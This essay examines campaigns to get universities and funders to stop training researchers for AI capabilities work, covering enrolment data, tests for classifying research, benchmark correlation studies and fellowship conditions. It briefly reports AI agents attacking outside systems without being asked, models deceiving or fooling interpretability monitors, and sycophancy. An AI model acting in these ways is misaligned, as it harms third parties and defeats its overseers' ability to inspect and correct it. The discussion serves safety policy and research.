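# Persuading the institutions that train AI researchers to stop advancing AI capabilities

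## What is being proposed, and how do people become machine-learning researchers?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire their abilities from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence is built with it, including the chatbots and software agents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell. The people who improve these systems mostly learned how to do so at university. They took a degree in computing or a related subject, many stayed for a doctorate, and then a company or another university hired them.

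Some people who believe that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe want to influence the supply of AI researchers. The simplest proposal is to persuade the schools, departments, funders and governments that train machine-learning researchers to stop training them to make AI more powerful. Milder versions would change what students work on without reducing their number.

*Capabilities work* means research whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. For example, a training method that reaches the same performance at a tenth of the cost is capabilities work. *Safety work* means research meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable or better understood, or to measure their dangers. Many projects do some of both, so real research can be hard to classify. *Compute* is the computing power that researchers use to train models and run experiments.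 A *frontier company* is one that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which takes a great deal of compute.

### Four aims

People argue past each other about this proposal because they have different aims in mind. There are at least four.

One aim is for fewer people to become machine-learning researchers, so success is measured by how many do. A university would serve this aim by closing its machine-learning doctorate, and a student would serve it by studying medicine instead. The lasting worry is that somebody else, or now an AI system, will fill the place that one person turned down.

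Redirection means moving a researcher from capabilities work to other work, such as safety or weather forecasting, so the number of trained people stays the same. Schemes that redirect researchers are easy to confuse with schemes that train fewer of them. A fellowship that brings physicists into AI safety enlarges the field and takes nobody out of capabilities work. A department that cuts its intake by a fifth may lose students who would have chosen safety.

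Delay means that dangerous capabilities arrive later than they otherwise would. It is a result, and the other aims are at most ways of achieving it. Limits on compute or publication could also produce delay, without involving the training of researchers. If it turns out that having fewer graduates would delay these capabilities by only a few days, someone who wants delay above all should work on something other than universities.

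The last aim is to change what the profession regards as acceptable, which doesn't require anyone to leave the field. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) gives the example of human cloning, which has obvious economic value but which scientists in very different countries barely pursue, even without an explicit agreement between those countries. Grace also points out that a norm can outlast agreement with the reasons for it, since people who fear reproach will often follow it and even enforce it. This aim is therefore easier than the others in one way, because persuading a minority might be enough, but it is also the hardest to measure.

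### Where the idea came from

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, published that essay in December 2022, and it has become the usual starting point. Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI were willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. Grace counted three things as slowing: making AI progress slower in general, shifting effort from riskier projects to other ones, and halting particular kinds of work until someone can show they are safe.

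Many of the possible actions Grace listed involve researchers. One could try to convince them, their funders and their institutions to stop advancing AI, or get them to stop without convincing them, through negotiation, payments or public reproof. One could also help researchers who already think their own work might kill everyone to act together. Grace did not claim to know that any of this should happen, but thought the first guess should be "probably". The evidence that it was feasible varied in quality. The median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, which suggests that some would be willing to listen. Grace also mentioned writing to about a thousand researchers in Asia and hearing back from perhaps a hundred, which suggests that some will reply but is weak evidence that they could be persuaded to stop.

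Seven weeks earlier, in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez had made a blunter case to the small community that works on AI alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. They recommended that 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers work on delaying the arrival of very powerful AI, and thought about 20 per cent were already doing so. Their main reason was that a year's delay would give every safety researcher an extra year to work, including the few best ones, each of whom might be worth more than fifty or a hundred median researchers.

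Larsen and colleagues also valued delays differently depending on when they occur. If a company stops after catching a nearly finished model misbehaving in tests, the months that follow are unusually valuable, because safety researchers know what kind of system they have to make safe and have capable AI assistants to help. They guessed that a year of this kind could be worth five to ten ordinary ones. Convincing some capabilities researchers to change jobs also causes delay, but it is spread thinly over the whole period and lacks those two advantages. The same would presumably be true if universities trained fewer of these researchers.

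*Ways to buy time*, a sequel by the same three writers, lists direct outreach to researchers among its three most important projects. It warns that clumsy outreach could make those researchers lose respect for the safety community. It also reports a complaint from Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that earlier outreach had forced the arguments into the format of machine-learning papers and left many readers confused about what makes an AI system safe.

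A commenter named Linch raised a numerical objection under the first of the two posts. Linch had heard that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and guessed that 30,000 people were advancing capabilities. On those figures, one extra safety researcher increases the safety effort by a three-hundredth, while one capabilities researcher who quits reduces the capabilities effort by a thirty-thousandth. A person would have to be a hundred times better suited to buying time than to safety research for buying time to be the better choice. The estimates were rough and are now four years old, and the calculation leaves out differences between people. On the same figures, when a researcher moves from capabilities to safety, almost all of the benefit comes from the added safety work rather than from slowing capabilities.

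Zach Stein-Perlman's "Slowing AI: Foundations" (2023) shifted the discussion from whether to slow AI to which kinds of slowing would help, including who is slowed and when. Larsen and colleagues had already conceded that if only the companies most open to persuasion slow down, a less careful competitor may develop advanced AI first. Larsen thought this was the strongest argument against the whole approach. More recently, the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* has supported significant effort on what it calls capability restraint, but rejected the view that safety researchers should give up technical work to campaign for it.

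Most of this early writing concerned people who already had jobs. Larsen and colleagues said explicitly that they cared more about researchers at the leading companies than about academics. Appealing to the institutions that train researchers would reach people earlier, before they have a salary at a frontier company to give up. It would also take longer to have an effect, because a student persuaded today would not have become a trained researcher for years anyway.

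### From school to a first research job

No single body runs the training pipeline, the sequence of school, degree, doctorate and first job through which people become machine-learning researchers. Different people make the decisions at each stage, and they have different options for what to do about capabilities work. The best counts of students, degrees and jobs come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the 55th in a series on doctorate-granting computing departments in the United States and Canada. Its figures cover all of computing, of which machine learning is only a part.

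Education ministries and school boards decide what children learn first, and they are adding AI to the curriculum. More than 90 per cent of countries offer computer science in primary or secondary school, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). China and the United Arab Emirates made AI lessons compulsory from the 2025–26 school year.

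Taking a bachelor's degree is mainly the student's choice, within any limits the university sets on places. In 2025 the Computing Research Association counted 45,932 bachelor's degrees in computing at 117 departments and 27,515 master's degrees at 121. Most of these graduates will never do research. Master's students usually pay fees, so a department that turned them away would lose income.

Doctoral admission is the most selective stage, and professors make the decisions, usually in committee. The Computing Research Association counted 47,267 applications and 5,955 offers for 2025, or about one offer for every eight applications. The real odds were somewhat worse, since fewer departments reported their applications than their offers. The 141 departments that reported new students enrolled 3,140, an average of 22 each, so if an average department admitted no one, the year's intake would fall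 by about 0.7 per cent.

In the 63 departments that reported every year, applications rose from 19,913 in 2022 to 35,490 in 2025, but the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15 per cent in 2025. Some of the extra applications will be from the same students applying to more places, but there is plainly no shortage of applicants. If a campaign persuaded a thousand of them not to apply, it would mostly improve the chances of the rest, and the departments would fill the same seats. The number of seats depends on professors' time and on money.

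Doctoral students typically get their funding from a teaching post, a fellowship, or their supervisor's research grants. A funder that pays for a project therefore has some indirect influence over who gets trained. Supervisors have more influence, because they propose and approve topics and write the references that students need for their next job. They also teach students, mostly by example, what counts as a good problem, which lets them influence professional norms in a way that admissions committees can't.

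Many students also need a government's permission to study and work. Of the 2,803 people who began a computer science doctorate in 2025, at least 64 per cent were neither citizens nor permanent residents of the country where they enrolled, and departments did not know the status of another 225. Immigration officials therefore have a lot of power over who becomes a machine-learning researcher. They can refuse students a visa after professors have admitted them, and can refuse them permission to work after they graduate.

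Companies offer doctoral students summer internships, which give them compute and data that few universities can match and often lead to a job offer. Companies also hire people without doctorates, so even complete control over doctoral training would not close every route into the field. Very few graduates go into government. In 2024, 62.75 per cent of new AI doctorate holders in the United States and Canada went to industry and 31.59 per cent to academia, according to Stanford HAI. For computing as a whole, the industry share was 61.4 per cent in 2025, close to the 60.4 per cent of 2020.

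The move of most AI doctorates into industry is fairly recent. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, writing in *Science* in 2023, found that the share going to companies rose from about a fifth in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. *AI in Academia*, a commentary on the Stanford data, gives a peak of 77 per cent in 2022. By 2024 the share had fallen to 62.75 per cent, but the number of new AI doctorates had grown by 22 per cent. For every 100 graduates in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and about 77 went to industry in each year. Companies hired as many as before, and universities took all the additional graduates. Two years is a short period, and hiring could pick up again. But training more people did not put more of them into companies over that period, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that training fewer would reduce the number who go there.

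### The fall in computing enrolment

The number of new computing students began to fall while campaigners were discussing whether to reduce the supply of AI researchers. The Computing Research Association compared new student numbers for 2024 and 2025 in departments that reported both years. It also tracked computer science alone in a smaller set of departments over a longer period.

| New students | All computing, 2024 | All computing, 2025 | Change, all computing | Change, computer science only |
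|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 38,837 | 39,313 | +1.2% | −12.9% |
| Master's | 22,681 | 19,282 | −15.0% | −10.3% |
| Doctoral | 3,419 | 2,982 | −12.8% | −15.0% |

The two bachelor's figures seem to conflict, but the wider count includes computer engineering and information degrees, and part of the gap may come from students choosing those subjects over computer science. The two counts also draw on different departments, so the difference between them is not reliable.

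A broader source is the National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit that tracks enrolment at nearly all American universities. According to its report *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026), the number of undergraduates studying computing at four-year institutions fell by 8.1 per cent in autumn 2025, to about 606,000. Graduate enrolment in computing fell by 14.0 per cent, according to the organisation's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling*, and the decline continued into spring 2026 even as overall undergraduate numbers grew by 1.3 per cent. The Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science* describes the autumn drop as the largest in one year for any major since at least 2020. The drop moved computer science from the fourth-largest undergraduate subject to the sixth.

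Students seem to have turned away mostly because they expect fewer jobs. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*, an article from a trade site for technology workers, connects the fall to students' expectation that AI coding tools will leave less work for graduates in computer science and software engineering. The article is a journalistic account of students' mood, and motives are harder to measure than enrolment. At the graduate level, the Computing Research Association attributes the drop in total enrolment to weak new intakes, the graduation of the very large classes that entered in 2021 and 2022, and visa and immigration problems. It does not list moral objection to building AI as a cause.

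Worse job prospects cut the major's enrolment by a twelfth in one year without any organised campaign, which gives a sense of scale. The effect on research takes much longer to appear. In the same year that 12.8 per cent fewer doctoral students started, departments awarded 14.4 per cent more doctorates, because the people graduating had entered in the boom years at the start of the decade. A doctorate commonly takes five years or more, so the smaller class that entered in 2025 will not have most of its effect on AI research before about 2030.

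### Company leaders ask for a slower pace

Since July 2026, a department that hears this proposal can no longer reply that the AI industry itself sees no need to slow down. That month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement on the prospect that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. The signatories warned that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These people are at the far end of the training pipeline and know the arguments for caution well. They asked for the means to slow down, but did not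 promise to stop capabilities work or leave it.

One researcher, Jacob Coxon, did leave the industry. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and when he quit in early September he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives a timeline of that day. The essay came out at 10 a.m. Washington time. Within about an hour Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, though the details needed work.

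In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, and Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies and governments in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. Amodei also criticized the people who had wanted a slowdown in 2023, arguing that the models of that time were too weak to teach safety researchers much. Larsen and colleagues had made a similar point, that late delays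 are worth more than early ones.

Many people doubted the call to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the call was an attempt to capture regulators or an election-season stunt. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way. Amodei had already conceded part of this point, saying that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead.

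None of the three steps concerns universities, and a doctorate takes longer than the extra year or two Amodei hoped to gain. Amodei has, however, made an admission about where researchers choose to work that supporters of the proposal can use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but it also described what happens when a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The story flatters Anthropic, and the recruits all still went to work at a frontier company. It is nonetheless testimony from someone who hires researchers by the thousand that employers change their conduct when good candidates refuse them and say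 why.

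## Which research counts as advancing capabilities?

A funder that wants to stop paying for capabilities work, or a department that wants its students to stop doing it, has to say which research counts. Defining capabilities work by its main effect is clear in principle, but the effect only shows after the research is done, and assessors have only a proposal of a few pages. A usable test should usually lead two assessors to the same verdict on that proposal, and applicants shouldn't be able to pass by changing the wording. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) noted in *Safetywashing* that researchers have an incentive to present capabilities work as safety work when they apply to grantmakers who care about safety.

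### Four possible tests

The simplest test is the researcher's intention. It would catch anyone who openly wants to build more powerful models. Intention also helps somewhat in predicting what researchers will do, since a student who worries about AI may drop a line of work that turns out to be dangerous. But the test would miss safety-minded people whose results make AI more capable anyway, and it is hard to apply to strangers. In the discussion under *Defining alignment research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one participant uses the example of Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the inner workings of neural networks. The participant argues that if intention defined alignment research, someone could read everything Olah has written on the subject and still have to look into Olah's social circle to know whether it qualified.

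A second option is to judge research by its expected effect on general ability, meaning performance across many ordinary tasks such as reasoning and planning. This is closest to what campaigners care about, and it would count a cheaper training method as advancing capabilities whatever its inventor's motives. But it requires forecasting that effect, and experts disagree about such forecasts. It would also miss narrow skills that are dangerous in themselves. A reply to *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a forum post from late 2026, gives the example of making models better at finding flaws in the schemes people use to control them. Hardly anyone is trying to teach models this skill, so an outsider who did could make a large difference, whereas AI companies already work so hard on general ability that an outsider adds little to it.

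Assessors could instead measure how much compute a project uses. Training compute predicts a finished model's capability well. Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 96.5 per cent between training compute and general ability in models that had not yet had chat training. But compute is a poor guide to the value of an idea. Adding "let's think step by step" to a question takes almost no compute, yet it improved models' answers on many kinds of problem, and *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* credits it with leading to today's reasoning models. Since few universities can match a company's compute, a threshold high enough to single out frontier training would exempt nearly all university research.

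Finally, a funder could publish a list of topics. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) contains something close to this, a checklist for researchers that includes efficiency, scalability, reasoning, planning, optimization, helpfulness and AI systems that improve themselves. An administrator could apply such a list without help, but topics are broad and the meanings of their names change. Scalable oversight, for example, began as the study of how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly use the term for work that makes models better at mathematics. A funder with scalable oversight on its approved list would pay for that work too.

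### Weighing safety against general ability

The most developed version of the expected-effect test comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika. They start from the point that greater intelligence can make an AI system safer, because the system makes fewer blunders, or more dangerous, because it can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it escapes control. If a researcher improves a model's score on some measure of safety without raising its general ability, the researcher has fairly clearly made the model safer. If general ability rises too, the overall effect is uncertain. They call this incidental rise in general ability a *capabilities externality*.

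They recommend measuring both how much a new method improves the safety goal, such as spotting unusual inputs (anomaly detection), and how it affects a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. More accurate image models also tend to be better at spotting anomalies, so someone who merely trains a more accurate model will get a better detector and should get no credit for it. The method has to improve anomaly detection by more than the gain in accuracy would predict. Cautious researchers can set themselves a stricter standard and look for methods that leave general ability almost unchanged.

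Hendrycks and Mazeika refer loosely to a safety–capabilities ratio, but safety and capabilities have no common unit. Two assessors could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a large gain in safety justifies a modest gain in capabilities.

The measurements also need a finished method, so an assessor with only a proposal has to rely on the checklist. In it, researchers state how their work improves safety more than general ability, how it might hasten dangerous AI, and whether it advances any of the listed topics. In a completed example on anomaly detection, the researchers admit that their work might improve active learning, a technique for choosing which data a model should learn from. They leave the capabilities box unticked because the two fields have had little contact. That judgement is reasonable, but they were assessing their own project. Students now learn the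 same general idea from AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook page with advice for researchers to watch for capabilities externalities.

### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, wanted to use data instead of arguments to decide which topics count as safety. They looked at benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks for AI models, and checked whether those presented as measures of safety measured something other than general ability.

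They began by collecting the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of ability, covering things like school mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that all twelve were comparable. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores along which the models differ most. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight on that benchmark, the model's capabilities score is

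*C*ᵢ = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

This one number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models. They then ran the same models on each safety benchmark, arranged the scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with *C*. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 100 per cent if the models rank in the same order on safety as on capability and −100 per cent if the order is exactly reversed. They repeated the calculation with training compute in place of *C* for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

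They judged what counts as a high correlation by comparison with the ability benchmarks, which correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. They treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

| Benchmark | Property it concerns | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
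| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, for oversight research | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

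Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. A company could improve its results on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, a practice called safetywashing. Other safety results got worse as models became more capable. More capable models flattered their users more and knew more that would help someone build a weapon, so nobody can assume that capabilities work makes AI safer overall.

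A funder should be careful with these numbers because they classify benchmarks, not research projects. A student who makes a given model more truthful without making it more capable has improved truthfulness, even though more capable models tend to score higher on TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed can isolate a safety property, but say later researchers tend to ignore such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular. A funder can use a high correlation to identify benchmarks that should not be accepted, on their own, as proof that a project improved safety.

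Later work supports the general finding but casts doubt on some of the details. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. For bias, this differs from the 2024 results, in which the main benchmarks correlated only weakly with ability. Accuracy on a question set called BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, had more in common with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

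Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's format predicted its correlations with other benchmarks better than its subject did. Scores on tests graded by another AI model tend to agree with one another, and a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests behaved like other multiple-choice tests. Most of the twelve ability benchmarks in the 2024 study were multiple-choice, as was its version of TruthfulQA, so some of the overlap between them may come from the format.

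Correlations based on small samples of models can also be unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels them safe or unsafe. Across nine models, the share of safe records correctly labelled had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Across twenty models, the correlation was 0.16. When the same answers were scored in a way that also gave credit for spotting unsafe records, it was 0.71. The 2024 study used 26 models, so its figures near 80 per cent are probably not flukes, but a benchmark close to the 40 per cent line could easily be on the wrong side of it.

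The finding that more capable AI can be less safe in some ways has held up better. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several benchmarks on which more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own, though it calls the evidence preliminary.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard example of safety research that also raised capabilities. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they rated highly. Researchers who worried about AI developed much of RLHF as a first step towards getting AI systems to do what people want, but it also made chatbots far more useful.

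*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, by a researcher who worked on the technique at OpenAI, argues that harder safety problems, such as models that learn to mislead the people rating them, are difficult to study until somebody has built the basic version. More ambitious plans, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need the same machinery. The paper argues that the effect on capabilities was limited because safety researchers were a small share of the field, other methods worked nearly as well, and companies would have developed the technique sooner or later. It adds that avoiding RLHF would have left people underestimating AI for longer, with a more abrupt jump when they caught up.

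Hendrycks and Mazeika had already rejected the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future problems. They said many neglected safety problems could be studied without doing so, and that the rest of the field would supply the capabilities anyway. They also pointed out that people prefer smarter models, so training a model on people's preferences over ordinary tasks tends to make it smarter.

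A reader replying to the essay made the sharpest criticism, blaming RLHF for most of ChatGPT's success and ChatGPT for about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The author thought this was far too high, but after learning that the critic was comparing it with total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023, was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. The author guessed that this might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as other AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. Multiplying the author's guess by five gives five to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that a race between companies would make the effect much larger.

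They still disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF. The author believed that training on well-written sample conversations would have caused a similar sensation. The critic pointed to Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot that was apparently trained without RLHF and behaved too badly to sell. But the critic was relying on another forum user's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney, and the example would be good evidence only if that were clear.

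Another reader noticed that the argument "someone would have done it anyway" cancels the benefits of the research as well as the harms. The author replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, still matters, which is true but applies to the harms too. An assessor using the expected-effect test would have had good reason to flag RLHF, and could still have decided to fund it if a delay of a few weeks seemed less valuable than what safety researchers would learn.

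### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It matters for safety because a model might learn to deceive people, and its behaviour might not reveal this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that nobody had found solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world use because researchers could not catch models "red-handed" thinking deceptive or power-seeking thoughts. Good enough interpretability would settle arguments about these risks that otherwise remain theoretical.

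The worry is that understanding how a model works can also help people build better ones. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, openly describes this use. Its example is a model learning from mathematics written in pirate slang. Normally the model picks up both the mathematics and the slang. With interpretability tools, engineers can see which parts of the model each lesson would change, then keep the mathematics and discard the slang. The company expects this approach to help align models with human values and to let them learn from much less data. Learning from less data makes training cheaper, which counts as advancing capabilities.

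Another objection, unrelated to speed, is that training a model against the same tools inspectors use to check it may teach the model to fool them. Goodfire suggests using one set of techniques for training and another for testing. It also reports that a detector for made-up facts still worked after long training when engineers ran it on a frozen copy of the model. The efficiency gains had mostly yet to be shown when the company wrote this. The case against interpretability is weaker than the case against RLHF was, because nobody can yet point to an interpretability product with an effect like ChatGPT's.

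### Three doctoral projects

Suppose a department receives three proposals from prospective doctoral students. These are invented, but each resembles work that students do.

The first student wants to reduce carbon emissions by halving the compute needed to train a language model, and will experiment on small models. The second wants to detect deception by reading a model's internal activity. Small models rarely show deception worth studying, so this student needs a lot of computing time on the largest models available for download. The third wants to train a modest image classifier to find tumours in scans.

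| Test | Efficient training | Detecting deception | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Expected effect on general ability | Stop | Allow, with some doubt | Allow |
| Scale of compute | Allow | Stop | Allow |
| Named topics | Stop | Allow | Stop, if read literally |

Asking about intention would stop none of the three students, since they all mean well. The compute threshold gives the worst result, because it stops the only safety project and allows the one that would make every future training run cheaper. The topic list catches efficient training, but Hendrycks and Mazeika's list includes classification, so an administrator who applied it literally would also reject the tumour project. They warn that no single answer on their checklist is decisive. That is sensible advice, but a list that needs judgment loses its main attraction, which is that anyone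 can apply it.

The expected-effect test gives the most defensible answers here. The deception project might advance capabilities, because someone could use its detector as a training signal, as Goodfire did with a detector for made-up facts, and get a more reliable and saleable model. Most assessors would probably accept that risk, but they would need to know the field to notice it. A funder drafting grant conditions, or a university ethics panel, could save effort by using a topic list to pick out doubtful proposals and asking specialists to judge only those. The list would have to be broad, because specialists would never see a proposal it missed.

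A project that was rightly approved can also turn into capabilities work. Labelled medical scans are scarce, so the third student might spend the second year inventing a way for models to learn from unlabelled images. This would count as advancing capabilities if the method worked on any kind of image.

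## What can philanthropists do?

Once a foundation has decided what it regards as capabilities work, it can stop funding a topic by leaving it out of the next call for proposals, without a vote by a parliament or a faculty. But it can't prevent anyone from taking money elsewhere, so philanthropists work mainly by making some choices more attractive than others. How well this works depends a good deal on how much the other choices pay.

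### Paying for doctorates in other topics

A doctoral student paid from a supervisor's research grant generally has to work on whatever the grant is for. An outside fellowship gives the student more freedom and costs the supervisor little. Funders can therefore use fellowships to redirect students while they are choosing a field, without asking professors to give anything up.

The clearest example is the *Technical PhD Fellowships* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Each fellow receives tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. Excluding tuition and fees, that comes to about $210,000 per student over the five years.

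The institute lists fifteen recipients of the fellowship, eight in the class of 2022 and two in the class of 2025. Computing departments take in thousands of doctoral students a year, so the fellowship is far too small to change the size of the field. Many fellows were probably heading for safety work anyway, since the fellowship is for people who already plan to do it. The institute took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the fellowship, and has given no date for reopening it.

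Even a few fellows can matter if they go on to train others. Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, and the institute lists eleven papers from Jin's lab. Three other fellows worked together on a 2023 paper about the limitations of RLHF.

The institute pays for research that could reduce the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. "Increasing the general competence of AI systems" does not automatically qualify, but it can as part of a coherent plan for reducing that risk. The institute therefore considers both the expected effect of the research and the researcher's intentions. Of the three invented students in the previous section, the one detecting deception would be a natural candidate for funding. The one making training cheaper would need a persuasive plan, and the one looking for tumours would need another funder, even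 if the project were harmless.

A fellowship can also get a professor involved in safety research. The institute's postdoctoral fellowship offered $80,000 a year in the round that closed in January 2024. Applicants need a mentor, usually a professor, who promises in writing to support their safety research, according to *Future of Life Institute*, a Harvard notice for its researchers.

### Conditions on later employment

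The Future of Life Institute also tries to influence where its doctoral fellows work afterwards. Each new fellow has to acknowledge the institute's view that it is bad for humanity, on balance, to take any job, even on a safety team, at a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence and isn't pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. A fellow who joins one within two years of finishing the fellowship agrees to give half their gross pay each month, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that both sides accept.

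The clause works more like a 50 per cent tax than a ban. Suppose a frontier company offers a new graduate $400,000 a year, which is within the range such companies have advertised for research posts. After the donation the graduate has $200,000 before tax, which is still five times the stipend. A university offering $150,000 would lose on pay alone, although it would beat a company offering $250,000. The company has to pay twice as much as a rival employer to leave the graduate equally well off, which frontier companies can often afford.

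A fellow could also spend two years elsewhere and then join a company without owing any donations. One who joins sooner faces an open-ended commitment, because the published wording gives no end date for the donations. The company can also hire someone who never made the promise. The clause may affect fellows' opinions of these employers more than it limits the employers' supply of staff.

Other large funders support work both to gain AI's benefits and to reduce its risks. The leaders of Coefficient Giving, one of the biggest private funders of AI safety and known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, explained why they do this in a late 2025 newsletter (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Schmidt Sciences, founded by Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supports both the use of AI in science and research on AI safety. Neither organisation is known to require grantees to give up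 capabilities work or stay away from frontier companies, but funders seldom publish individual grant agreements, so some may include such conditions.

Funders can also set conditions on how people do research instead of where they work later. Life-science funders who sign NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) promise to review biosafety and biosecurity before they award a grant, to check afterwards whether the researchers followed good practice, and to make someone responsible for this. Under a similar scheme in AI, a professor might fill in something like Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist when applying, then answer questions a year later about whether the project had turned into a general training method. A check during the grant would catch changes of direction that no assessor could see in the proposal. It would also take time from both the professor and the funder, and the funder would have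 to be willing to stop paying.

### Refusals, endowed posts and compute

When a foundation turns down a professor's proposal, the professor will usually send it to another funder. If that funder says yes, the refusal mainly delays the work by a few months. If nobody else pays, the professor takes on fewer students or offers them a different topic. A quiet refusal therefore has little effect in a field with many funders. A public one may do more, because young researchers can learn from it which projects respected people consider unacceptable before they have worked on a topic for years.

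An endowed post lasts much longer than a grant of a few years. The donor gives a university a sum to invest, and the income pays a professor's salary. At a 4 per cent return, for example, $5 million would provide $200,000 a year indefinitely. The professor no longer has to please a new funder every few years, and students can join the group without fearing that its topic will go out of fashion. But the donor loses control, because the university normally chooses the professor, and a tenured professor can switch to other research.

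Buying compute gives a funder more control over the work, since the funder can grant computing time for a specific experiment. This would help the student trying to detect deception. If one high-end chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the institute's $10,000 research fund would buy only 4,000 hours, or about three weeks on a machine with eight chips. Paying for more could make safety work possible at universities that can't otherwise afford it, and give students a reason to stay there instead of joining a company for its computers. But skills and software from the approved experiments could also be useful for capabilities work.

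### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

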